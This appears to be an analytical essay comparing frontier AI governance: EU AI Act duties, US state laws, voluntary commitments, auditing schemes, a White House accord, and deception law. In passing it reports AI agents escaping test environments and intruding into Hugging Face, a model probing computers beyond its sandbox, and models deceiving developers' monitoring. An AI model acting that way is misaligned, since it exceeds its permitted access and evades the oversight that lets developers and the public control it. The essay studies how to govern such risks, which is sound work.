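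The EU AI Act requires a developer whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act does not require a document called a safety framework, but a code of practice, which companies may sign or decline, does call for one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, another law firm's guide, explains that the European Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, through its AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk.

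| Text | Whom it covers | Start | Incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Frameworks due by February 2025 | No deadline | Not required | None |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required | $1 million per violation |
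| New York RAISE Act | The same size tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same size tests | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
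| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where there is systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

States start the deadline for reporting an incident at different points. In California, companies have 15 days after discovering an incident. In New York and Illinois, they have 72 hours, which can start once a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish.

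All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. When a model deceives its developer's monitoring, the incident counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Some of the escapes from test environments that developers confirmed in September 2026 may fall outside the definition, because an agent can enter a third party's website without injuring anyone. California's list was broader until late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

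### A company with $20 billion in turnover

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outside experts test whether each model could help someone develop biological weapons, then releases a model without the test. The Seoul commitments give nobody the power to fine or otherwise punish the developer, though another law, such as one against deceiving consumers, might apply.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general could sue the company for failing to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of the company's $20 billion annual revenue. The maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue.

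*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for intentional or negligent breaches. For this company, the maximum would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, such as inadequate testing, because breaking a promise in a framework does not in itself breach the Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that companies can also be fined for supplying misleading information or refusing the Commission access to a model.

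Whether these sums would change the company's behaviour depends on what the test costs. If testing delayed the release by a week and the company lost 1% of that week's revenue as a result, the loss would be about $3.8 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the test in California even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for one violation. In the EU, it would run the test if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was greater than about 1 in 160.

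Actual fines may be far below the maximum, and in California they depend on the severity of the violation. SB 53 also leaves open how to count violations. A court might find several in one careless release, for example if the company also published a misleading report about its testing. Even so, it would take 600 maximum California fines to equal the EU maximum. Publicity from a lawsuit could hurt the company more than the fine.

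Lawmakers had considered larger penalties. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million, then $300 million. Early versions of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million. New York cut its own maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

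### The case for self-governance

The argument for leaving the rules to companies has four premises:

1. Models change faster than legislatures can act.
2. Developers understand their models better than officials do.
3. Companies can revise a rule as soon as they learn that it is wrong.
4. A company's policy can follow its model across borders.

Companies have mostly moved faster than states. They had only nine months after Seoul to publish their frameworks, while in New York 18 months will have passed between the legislature's vote and the law's start date, and Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. Legislatures can move faster when they know what they want. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and that it would take effect on 1 January 2026. But California's legislators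 could learn from a year-old veto, and developers had already shown what a framework looked like. Speed is a good reason to let companies go first, but a poor one for leaving the rules with them once a legislature has caught up.

Someone who has never tried to make a model refuse a dangerous request will probably write a bad rule about refusals. Technical knowledge helps to measure a risk, but setting a threshold also means deciding how much risk other people should bear. An engineer may know that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts and still be no better placed than anyone else to say whether that rate is acceptable. Defenders of self-governance can reply that the two judgements are hard to separate, since a legislator who does not understand a test may choose a score that sounds safe but measures nothing useful. This danger is real, but officials can reduce it by hiring specialists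 and consulting developers, without letting the developers make the final decision.

Statutes become outdated quickly in AI. The American state laws have the same weakness Ansari found in the EU's threshold, because they don't count the computation a model performs when people use it. They do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving a model after its first training run, so a developer cannot avoid the laws by shifting training to these later stages. A company could fix a gap in its own threshold the day it noticed it.

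A company could weaken its own safety threshold on the day a rival released a better model. California's SB 53 requires companies to explain material changes, but they can do so after the change, and nobody has to approve the explanation. States have slower but safer ways to update their rules. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and New York's new office can add reporting duties without new legislation.

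New York's law covers only models with some connection to New York, while a company's own framework can apply to its models anywhere. This limit on the law matters less in practice because a developer is unlikely to build one model for New York and another for New Jersey, so a rule in one large market can change what the company does everywhere. Company frameworks can still cover models that a foreign developer never offers in the state, but only if that developer is willing to commit to one.

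Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that companies can write good rules quickly. The conclusion also depends on companies choosing strict rules and following them when that costs money, which none of the premises supports.

### The case for state regulation

One argument for state regulation is that it does not need a developer's consent. Companies can decline to make voluntary commitments, and DeepSeek never signed the ones made in Seoul. However, a law covers only the companies that legislators choose to include. In California, a start-up with revenue of $400 million that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a safety framework. The legislators accepted this gap knowingly, writing in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future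 and that further legislation may then be needed.

Exempting developers with low revenue leaves a significant gap, since low revenue does not make a developer's model safer. But a legislature can lower the revenue threshold without a start-up's consent, while a summit host can only ask the start-up to sign voluntary commitments. The revenue test also includes affiliates, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the rules by putting its frontier models in a small subsidiary. A company that has a minority stake in a laboratory but does not control it would not count as an affiliate.

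The second premise is that penalties make companies follow rules they would otherwise break. The $20 billion example casts doubt on this for the American laws. A prosecutor also has to learn of a breach before suing, and California has no routine inspections or outside audits that might reveal one. According to an Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier proposal would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but SB 53 does not require them.

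Supporters of the laws can answer that employees know what happens inside a company. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. These protections make detection more likely, though they cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the relevant risks. An engineer on another team who noticed the missing test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The small fines are still a problem, but a legislature can raise them.

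The third premise concerns authority. If a model helped somebody spread a pathogen, most of the victims would have had no part in the decision to release the model. People who impose such risks on others should have to justify themselves to them and be open to their correction. Legislators have to do this, at least with their own voters, but company executives do not. The argument concludes that legislators should set the limits.

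Californian legislators answer to Californians, while the models they regulate reach almost everyone. Elected officials may also hand the difficult choices to a regulator, a standards body or the companies themselves. These weaknesses are reasons for wider participation and closer public control, not for leaving the decision to executives, who answer to even fewer of the people at risk.

### Rating legitimacy

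Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tried to test such arguments systematically. He used six questions from political theory to rate six arrangements for governing AI on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. The voluntary commitments he rated were the White House promises of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

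| Dimension | What it asks | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can those subject to the decisions reasonably accept the reasons for them? | Failing | Strained |
| Accountability | Must decision-makers give information, justify themselves and face consequences? | Failing | Strained |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Adequate |
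| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Failing | Strained |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that works? | Strained | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Adequate |

Rost rated voluntary commitments the worst of the six arrangements. He argues that companies define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results, so no one outside the company oversees them. He rated the EU's law higher on every dimension but did not rate it strong on any. Elected representatives passed the law, but technical bodies without the same democratic mandate turn terms such as "fairness" into detailed standards.

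Several of the ratings are questionable. On legitimacy, Rost asks whether people could accept the reasons for a decision, but he marks an arrangement as "failing" if private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. Almost any private rule in this field would fail that test, however well the company explained its reasons. The rating therefore shows that the commitments are private and unaccountable to the public, but it does not measure how good the companies' reasons are.

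His claim that no body could impose consequences for poor performance was also partly out of date when the paper appeared in April 2026. He described SB 53 as covering incident reports, but the law, in force since January, also lets the attorney general seek a small penalty from a large developer that departs from its own framework. The Seoul commitments alone still carry no penalty.

Rost rated Britain's AI Security Institute as failing on corrigibility but voluntary commitments as only strained, because the laboratories can correct their own models. They can do so just as well when the institute is testing the models. On subsidiarity, he also rated voluntary commitments as strained, but his own criteria seem to require a harsher rating. Under those criteria, a fully private arrangement fails if no public authority governs an activity with substantial public impact. He acknowledges that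 subsidiarity fits private rules badly and that another analyst might leave it out.

The comparison with the EU is also uneven. Much of his evidence of strain in Europe concerns companies that assess their own high-risk systems and member states that were slow to appoint authorities. The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so those national delays are weak evidence about frontier AI. A comparison limited to frontier models might have favoured the EU more, or exposed other weaknesses.

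Rost acknowledges many of his study's limits, including that he was the only rater and had developed the framework himself, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. He also accepts that the commitments may perform badly because companies designed them to be voluntary, regardless of what the models can do. The argument about companies' authority does not depend on his scores. Nobody elected the executives who set the thresholds, and the people at risk cannot remove them. Still, a rule's legitimacy does not determine whether it keeps people safe, because a company might protect the public well without its permission, and a legislature with every right to regulate might set a useless limit.

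### Rules that do not fit either type

A company's rules can be stricter than state law. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, which none of the three state laws would have required, because none sets a level of danger at which releasing a model becomes illegal. In this case self-governance provided more protection than state regulation, but only while the company chose to withhold the model.

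Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for breaking a strict limit on catastrophic risk that it set in its own framework, while a competitor with a lax framework can do the same thing without penalty. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the first company to promise less, or to replace "we will not release" with "we will consider". New York's requirement for detail should make vague wording harder to defend, but it does not require stricter limits. The fines are probably too small to make companies weaken their frameworks on their own, but a company may also fear being accused of breaking the law.

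SB 53 and the laws modelled on it are a form of co-regulation. The state requires companies to have a safety framework and punishes them for departing from it, but the companies write the framework's rules and can change them.

A developer could set its threshold so high that it would release any model not almost certain to cause mass deaths. If it described that threshold clearly, published it and followed it, it would probably satisfy SB 53. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor would check the company's internal controls and whether it had substantially complied with the law, but would not have to judge whether the threshold is safe. The audit makes it harder for a company to pretend that it follows its framework. To stop a company from following a reckless framework, the state would need its own minimum standard or the power to reject frameworks.

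Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would go further in the companies' favour. Introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026, it would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless company could then defend itself against victims' claims by citing a document it had written itself. A developer could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, in which case Illinois would limit its liability in return for a voluntary commitment to follow foreign law.

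## Arrangements between company rules and state law

An Illinois bill would limit a developer's liability if the developer agrees to follow European rules. It is one of several attempts to give voluntary promises some legal weight. The EU invites companies to sign a code of practice as a way of complying with the AI Act. California has passed two laws on private auditors, and the White House has obtained a pledge from six companies. A company that breaks a promise it made on its own can also be liable under older laws against deception.

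| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Who can punish a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Experts whom the Commission's AI Office appointed | The company, then the AI Office | The Commission, for a breach of the AI Act |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors, under criteria from a state agency | Auditors that companies choose to hire | Nobody, since the state can act only against auditors |
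| White House accord | The companies that signed it | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody |
| Laws against deception | The company, through its own public claims | Federal and state enforcers | The same enforcers, usually through the courts or a binding order |

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms and doesn't explain, for example, what a good assessment of systemic risk contains. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and worked through more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops, according to the European Commission. Model developers commented alongside academics, civil society groups and copyright owners. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

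*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose a systemic risk.

Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice, which gives this code a legal basis that the Seoul commitments lacked. Signing is optional, and the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of intent to follow the code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that a signatory that follows it has breached the Act. The Irish law firm William Fry thinks the code may be the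 default way for some companies to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts harmonised standards, which are technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance.

The main benefit of signing the code is that compliance becomes easier to prove. If the AI Office asks how a company decided that hackers could not misuse a new model, a signatory can show that it followed the relevant part of the code. A company that has not signed first has to convince officials that its own method satisfies the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that officials will focus their enforcement on whether signatories are following the code. A company may opt out of a chapter but loses the benefit for that subject. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

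Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, counted 26 companies among the first signatories. By September 2026 the list had 21 names in addition to xAI. Many are European firms that do not build frontier models. Of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, only eight signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

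Meta's refusal to sign leaves a smaller gap than it would have left at Seoul, because Meta still has the same duties under the AI Act as its competitors and gives up only the easier way of proving that it meets them. But according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules for new models only one year after they started to apply, and for existing models only after two years. Until August 2026, therefore, no company, whether or not it had signed, risked a fine under these rules or could be sure how strictly officials would read the Act.

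Companies keep some influence over the code after signing it. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. But under Article 56(6), the Commission can approve a code through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation, and give it "general validity" across the EU. This would not require a new vote in the European Parliament, and it could make the code hard for even Meta to avoid.

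### Private regulators with public licences

In Europe, public officials do the final checking, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies do that work in the United States. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an American non-profit, and at two think tanks. He took much of his inspiration from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who had called for more openness at Seoul, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

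Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies. Each body writes its own safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them, and audits those developers annually. Developers choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that join gain protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when somebody else misuses their models. The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a system escapes from a test environment and defrauds people.

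Ball offers this protection because he thinks courts are badly placed to judge misuse. Nobody sues a power company because a criminal used its electricity, and he argues that AI will become just as basic to the economy. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells spring water that gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything drinkers later did with that intelligence, the business would soon fail. He also worries that juries with no technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them.

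One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that a power company cannot tell what its customers do with the current, while an AI developer can read requests, refuse them and ban the people who send them. Ball's own paper lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility. If only the developer can monitor requests, it seems fair to hold it responsible for doing so carelessly.

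If a customer used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer had been careless but not grossly so, the hospital could sue the customer, who might be penniless or abroad, but could not recover damages from the developer. Ball suggests softer versions. One would limit the protection to incidents below a certain size, for example $500 million of property damage. Another would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise. He concedes that some companies might then decline to join. Because the scheme is voluntary, it has to reward developers for taking part, and much of the reward under this plan comes from limiting what people harmed by the models can recover.

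Companies that can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball would have the commission revoke the licence of a negligent private body, which would end its clients' protection from lawsuits. A developer would then have reason to avoid a lax body, since a disaster at a competitor using the same body could expose it to lawsuits too. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it. If three of the largest developers relied on the same body, revoking its licence would punish two of them for the third one's failure. The threat is more credible against a body with one or two small clients.

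### What California enacted

Fathom took a similar idea to the California legislature. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. An early version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have given civil immunity for harm from an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model.

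Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, later replaced this bargain with a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials that would write voluntary standards (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*). Another draft let auditors assess a model against an "advanced safety standard" as well as against state law (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis, *SB 813*). The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no immunity, commission or advanced standard.

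The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is mainly about auditors. By 1 January 2028 California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which may be companies, universities or non-profits. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of the audited company's control. A recognised auditor may charge the company it audits market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors and convene working groups on standards. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help decide what a competent audit looks like.

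Developers don't have to hire these auditors. In a lawsuit over harm from a developer's model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present a favourable audit in court, but the victim can still argue that the developer was careless. California has therefore kept the approved private checkers from Ball's plan but dropped the legal protection meant to attract developers to them. Customers or insurers might still insist on an audit, but the law gives a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny little reason to request one.

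The companion law has more force. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor need only supply contact details, a description of its services in up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. The state makes clear that it does not endorse anyone on the register.

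The rules on conduct are more demanding. An auditor must refuse the work if it has a relationship that could impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate a system that it helped to build. It may not assign the audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and nobody working on the audit may look for a job at the company until the audit ends. An earlier version would also have banned auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed that ban, so they could apply as soon as the audit is finished. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

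Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the audited company. It must cover any deficiencies, whether the company followed its own safety protocols within the scope of the audit, and anything the auditor could not examine. The auditor keeps the supporting documents for ten years, but the bill does not require anybody to send the report to the state. The agency can investigate complaints. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, or refer the case to the attorney general.

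Since SB 53 requires no outside audit, California will have rules for auditors before it requires frontier developers to use them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and called the new laws a signal of what was to come. This is plausible, because a register would make mandatory audits easier to introduce. For now, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework.

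### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It describes four layers of control. The first is the company's monitoring, which should detect, for example, a model in training that begins to probe computers outside its test environment. The second is an internal team that should make sure that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it detects. The third is an external auditor, who assesses whether these controls work as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure that managers deal with the findings.

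Banks and listed companies have long used the same structure. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, applying it to AI has some promise because a duty to have working controls may stay useful longer than a detailed technical rule. The analysis also notes that the accord has no penalties, government certification or supervision by a federal agency. The board committee must see that problems are resolved, but the text does not specify what it must do about a serious one. At Seoul, companies promised to withhold a model in extreme cases. The accord provides for more checking than the Seoul commitments but sets no limit at which a company must stop.

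Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in the Axios report *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as a success in which the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. The accord supports either view, because a line in the text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time" but gives no date or condition. Trump had already chosen a voluntary scheme in June 2026, when he ordered officials to set up a way for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

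The accord became more specific on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA published the dates that the White House announced:

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place
- by 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls
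- by 31 January 2027, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether companies meet them, for example whether a company has an auditor by New Year's Day. Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply, so the first audits may cover controls that are still changing. The requirement for a board committee, which is supposed to act on bad news, has the weakest wording. A company that misses any of the dates will face no penalty.

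The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which carries antitrust risk. Competitors that agree to release products more slowly can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. According to Crowell & Moring's briefing, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The White House's sponsorship protects the companies politically, but a president's signature on a one-page pledge does not exempt them from antitrust law.

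### When a broken promise becomes deception

Companies can face legal consequences for a promise that no statute required them to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

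The developer in the earlier example publicly promises outside tests for biological dangers and then skips one. It did not have to make that statement, but once it sells the untested model, the statement is false, and a hospital choosing between two suppliers may have relied on it. The FTC could open a case on that basis, and state attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws.

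Privacy law shows how a government can enforce a company's own promises. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A first deception usually leads to an order rather than a fine, so the threat of a fine is greatest for a company already under an order.

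Safety promises are harder to enforce under deception law. Many contain phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it difficult to prove that a company broke them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never have heard of the developer's safety framework, let alone chosen the product because of it. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it will often mislead nobody. Deception law can therefore require a company to keep a promise or publicly withdraw it, but not to make a stronger one.

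The ban on unfair practices might reach further because it does not depend on a promise. The FTC would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. An AI agent that broke into people's accounts might meet that test even if its developer had published nothing about safety.

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an agency official had confirmed an FTC investigation into the industry. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is looking at potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and that the agency is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. FTC investigations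 are normally confidential. This one may concern broken safety promises, the escapes of AI agents or something else, and it may end without a case.

Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October and asked to report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. The group is considering, among other things, how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. It is probably the task force that met the companies in December. If so, one of its leaders is investigating some of the companies with which it agreed the voluntary timetable. This could give the accord some of the force that its text lacks, since a company under investigation has a reason to look cooperative. It could also tempt the government to accept compliance with the timetable instead of bringing a case.

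Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for the FTC to act. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer intrusion and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Their claim is based on what the agents did, so a carefully worded safety framework would not be enough to defeat it.

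### How voluntary terms became law, or did not

California most directly turned a company promise into a legal duty when it enacted SB 53, sixteen months after the Seoul summit. But the law binds a company to the promise to withhold a model whose risks remain too high only if the company includes that promise in its own framework. SB 813 took the opposite approach, and the legislature removed the immunity, the bill's strongest legal effect, before passing it.

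In the EU the law came first. Legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024 and left the details to a code that the experts finished a year later. The EU kept more of the promise to hold back a dangerous model than California did. Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as at Seoul, but now they have to defend those criteria to an office that can fine them. Under the Act, the Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, whether or not the company has signed the code.

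South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Those duties resemble the first three paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. The Act has no counterpart to the fourth, under which a company would withhold a model. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. The science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

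Britain has not turned the commitments into law. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but by autumn 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to impose such regulation.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Trahan was reworking in December, contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management and outside evaluation. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". The Democrats' victory in November improves the bill's chances in Congress, but the president can veto it.

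These cases suggest that legislators find it easier to require documents and reports than to make companies hold back models, partly because companies had already agreed to produce the documents, so a law added little burden. To make a company hold back a model, legislators would need to decide how much danger is too much. The ministers who promised at Seoul to work on shared thresholds did not settle that question. The EU came closest by asking each company to decide for itself while reserving the right to disagree.

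### Who controls the auditor

Both the accord and the new state laws rely on outside auditors. An auditor who takes instructions from the company may never get to test whether users can easily get round a model's refusals to help with pathogens. One whom the company chose and can dismiss may discover such a flaw a week before launch, but soften the finding for fear of losing the next contract. If only the company sees the full report, nobody else will know that it launched the model despite the warning.

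Under the accord, the company controls almost every part of the audit. It hires the auditor, and the accord sets no requirements for the auditor's qualifications or independence. The companies will develop the standards, so they also have a large say in what the auditor examines. Nothing in the accord protects an auditor from dismissal after a critical report. The board committee receives the findings, but the company need not publish them or send them to the government, so the public may have to take the company's word that it passed.

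Since 2002, US law has required the independent audit committee of a listed company to appoint, pay and oversee the firm that audits its accounts, so that executives cannot dismiss an auditor who finds a problem. A public board also inspects the auditing firms. The accord includes a similar committee but does not specify who hires the auditor, and it has no equivalent of the public board. A signatory could close the first gap on its own by letting the committee choose the auditor and decide when to replace it.

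In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to another form of outside scrutiny: embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can watch a model as it is developed, while an annual auditor sees the records the company has kept. Embedding should therefore help with what evaluators get to see, which is where the British institute has struggled.

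Because these commitments are voluntary, no public authority can make either company accept an evaluator it does not want or keep one it wants to remove. The contract sets the evaluator's pay, instructions and right to speak. An evaluator with a fixed term, funding from outside the company and permission to report serious dangers directly to a government would be fairly independent. One who needs the company's approval before telling anyone about those dangers could know a great deal and still be of little use to the public.

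State law protects auditors better, though unevenly. California's AB 1405 restricts conflicts of interest and lets the state remove a bad auditor from the register, but the company still picks the auditor and receives the report. In Illinois, officials are guaranteed only the redacted copy. Under Ball's plan, a developer could leave a strict private body for a more lenient one. He would limit the number of staff from the industry and might require them to sell their shares in AI companies. These rules would address personal conflicts of interest but not a private body's need to keep its clients.

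The EU's arrangement for testing models meets more of these criteria than any of the American ones. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. They answer to the Commission, so the company cannot choose or dismiss them. However, the Commission has to decide to use this power, while Illinois will require an audit every year.

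## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Outside audits of frontier developers have barely begun, so the public has to judge the companies largely by what they publish. A company can publish a safety framework without the thresholds it promised at Seoul, or write an excellent one and ignore it. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a company published a framework, whether it included what it promised, and whether it followed the framework. Each question is harder to answer than the one before, because published frameworks are public but most of the decisions made under them are visible only to insiders.

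### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, Google DeepMind through its parent company. The other eight of the 20 signatories had therefore not published the framework they had promised, which was the easiest part of the commitments to check. They were 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

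The total was still 12, including Anthropic, in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It lists Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having no published framework, and urges Mistral to publish a full one.

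Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that customers can download its open-weight models and build in their own safety controls, and that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is also a risk. This is a serious argument about what Mistral's framework should contain, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, which promised a framework, has not published a full one. Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice, which asks signatories to send a framework to the AI Office, so officials may have seen more than the public has.

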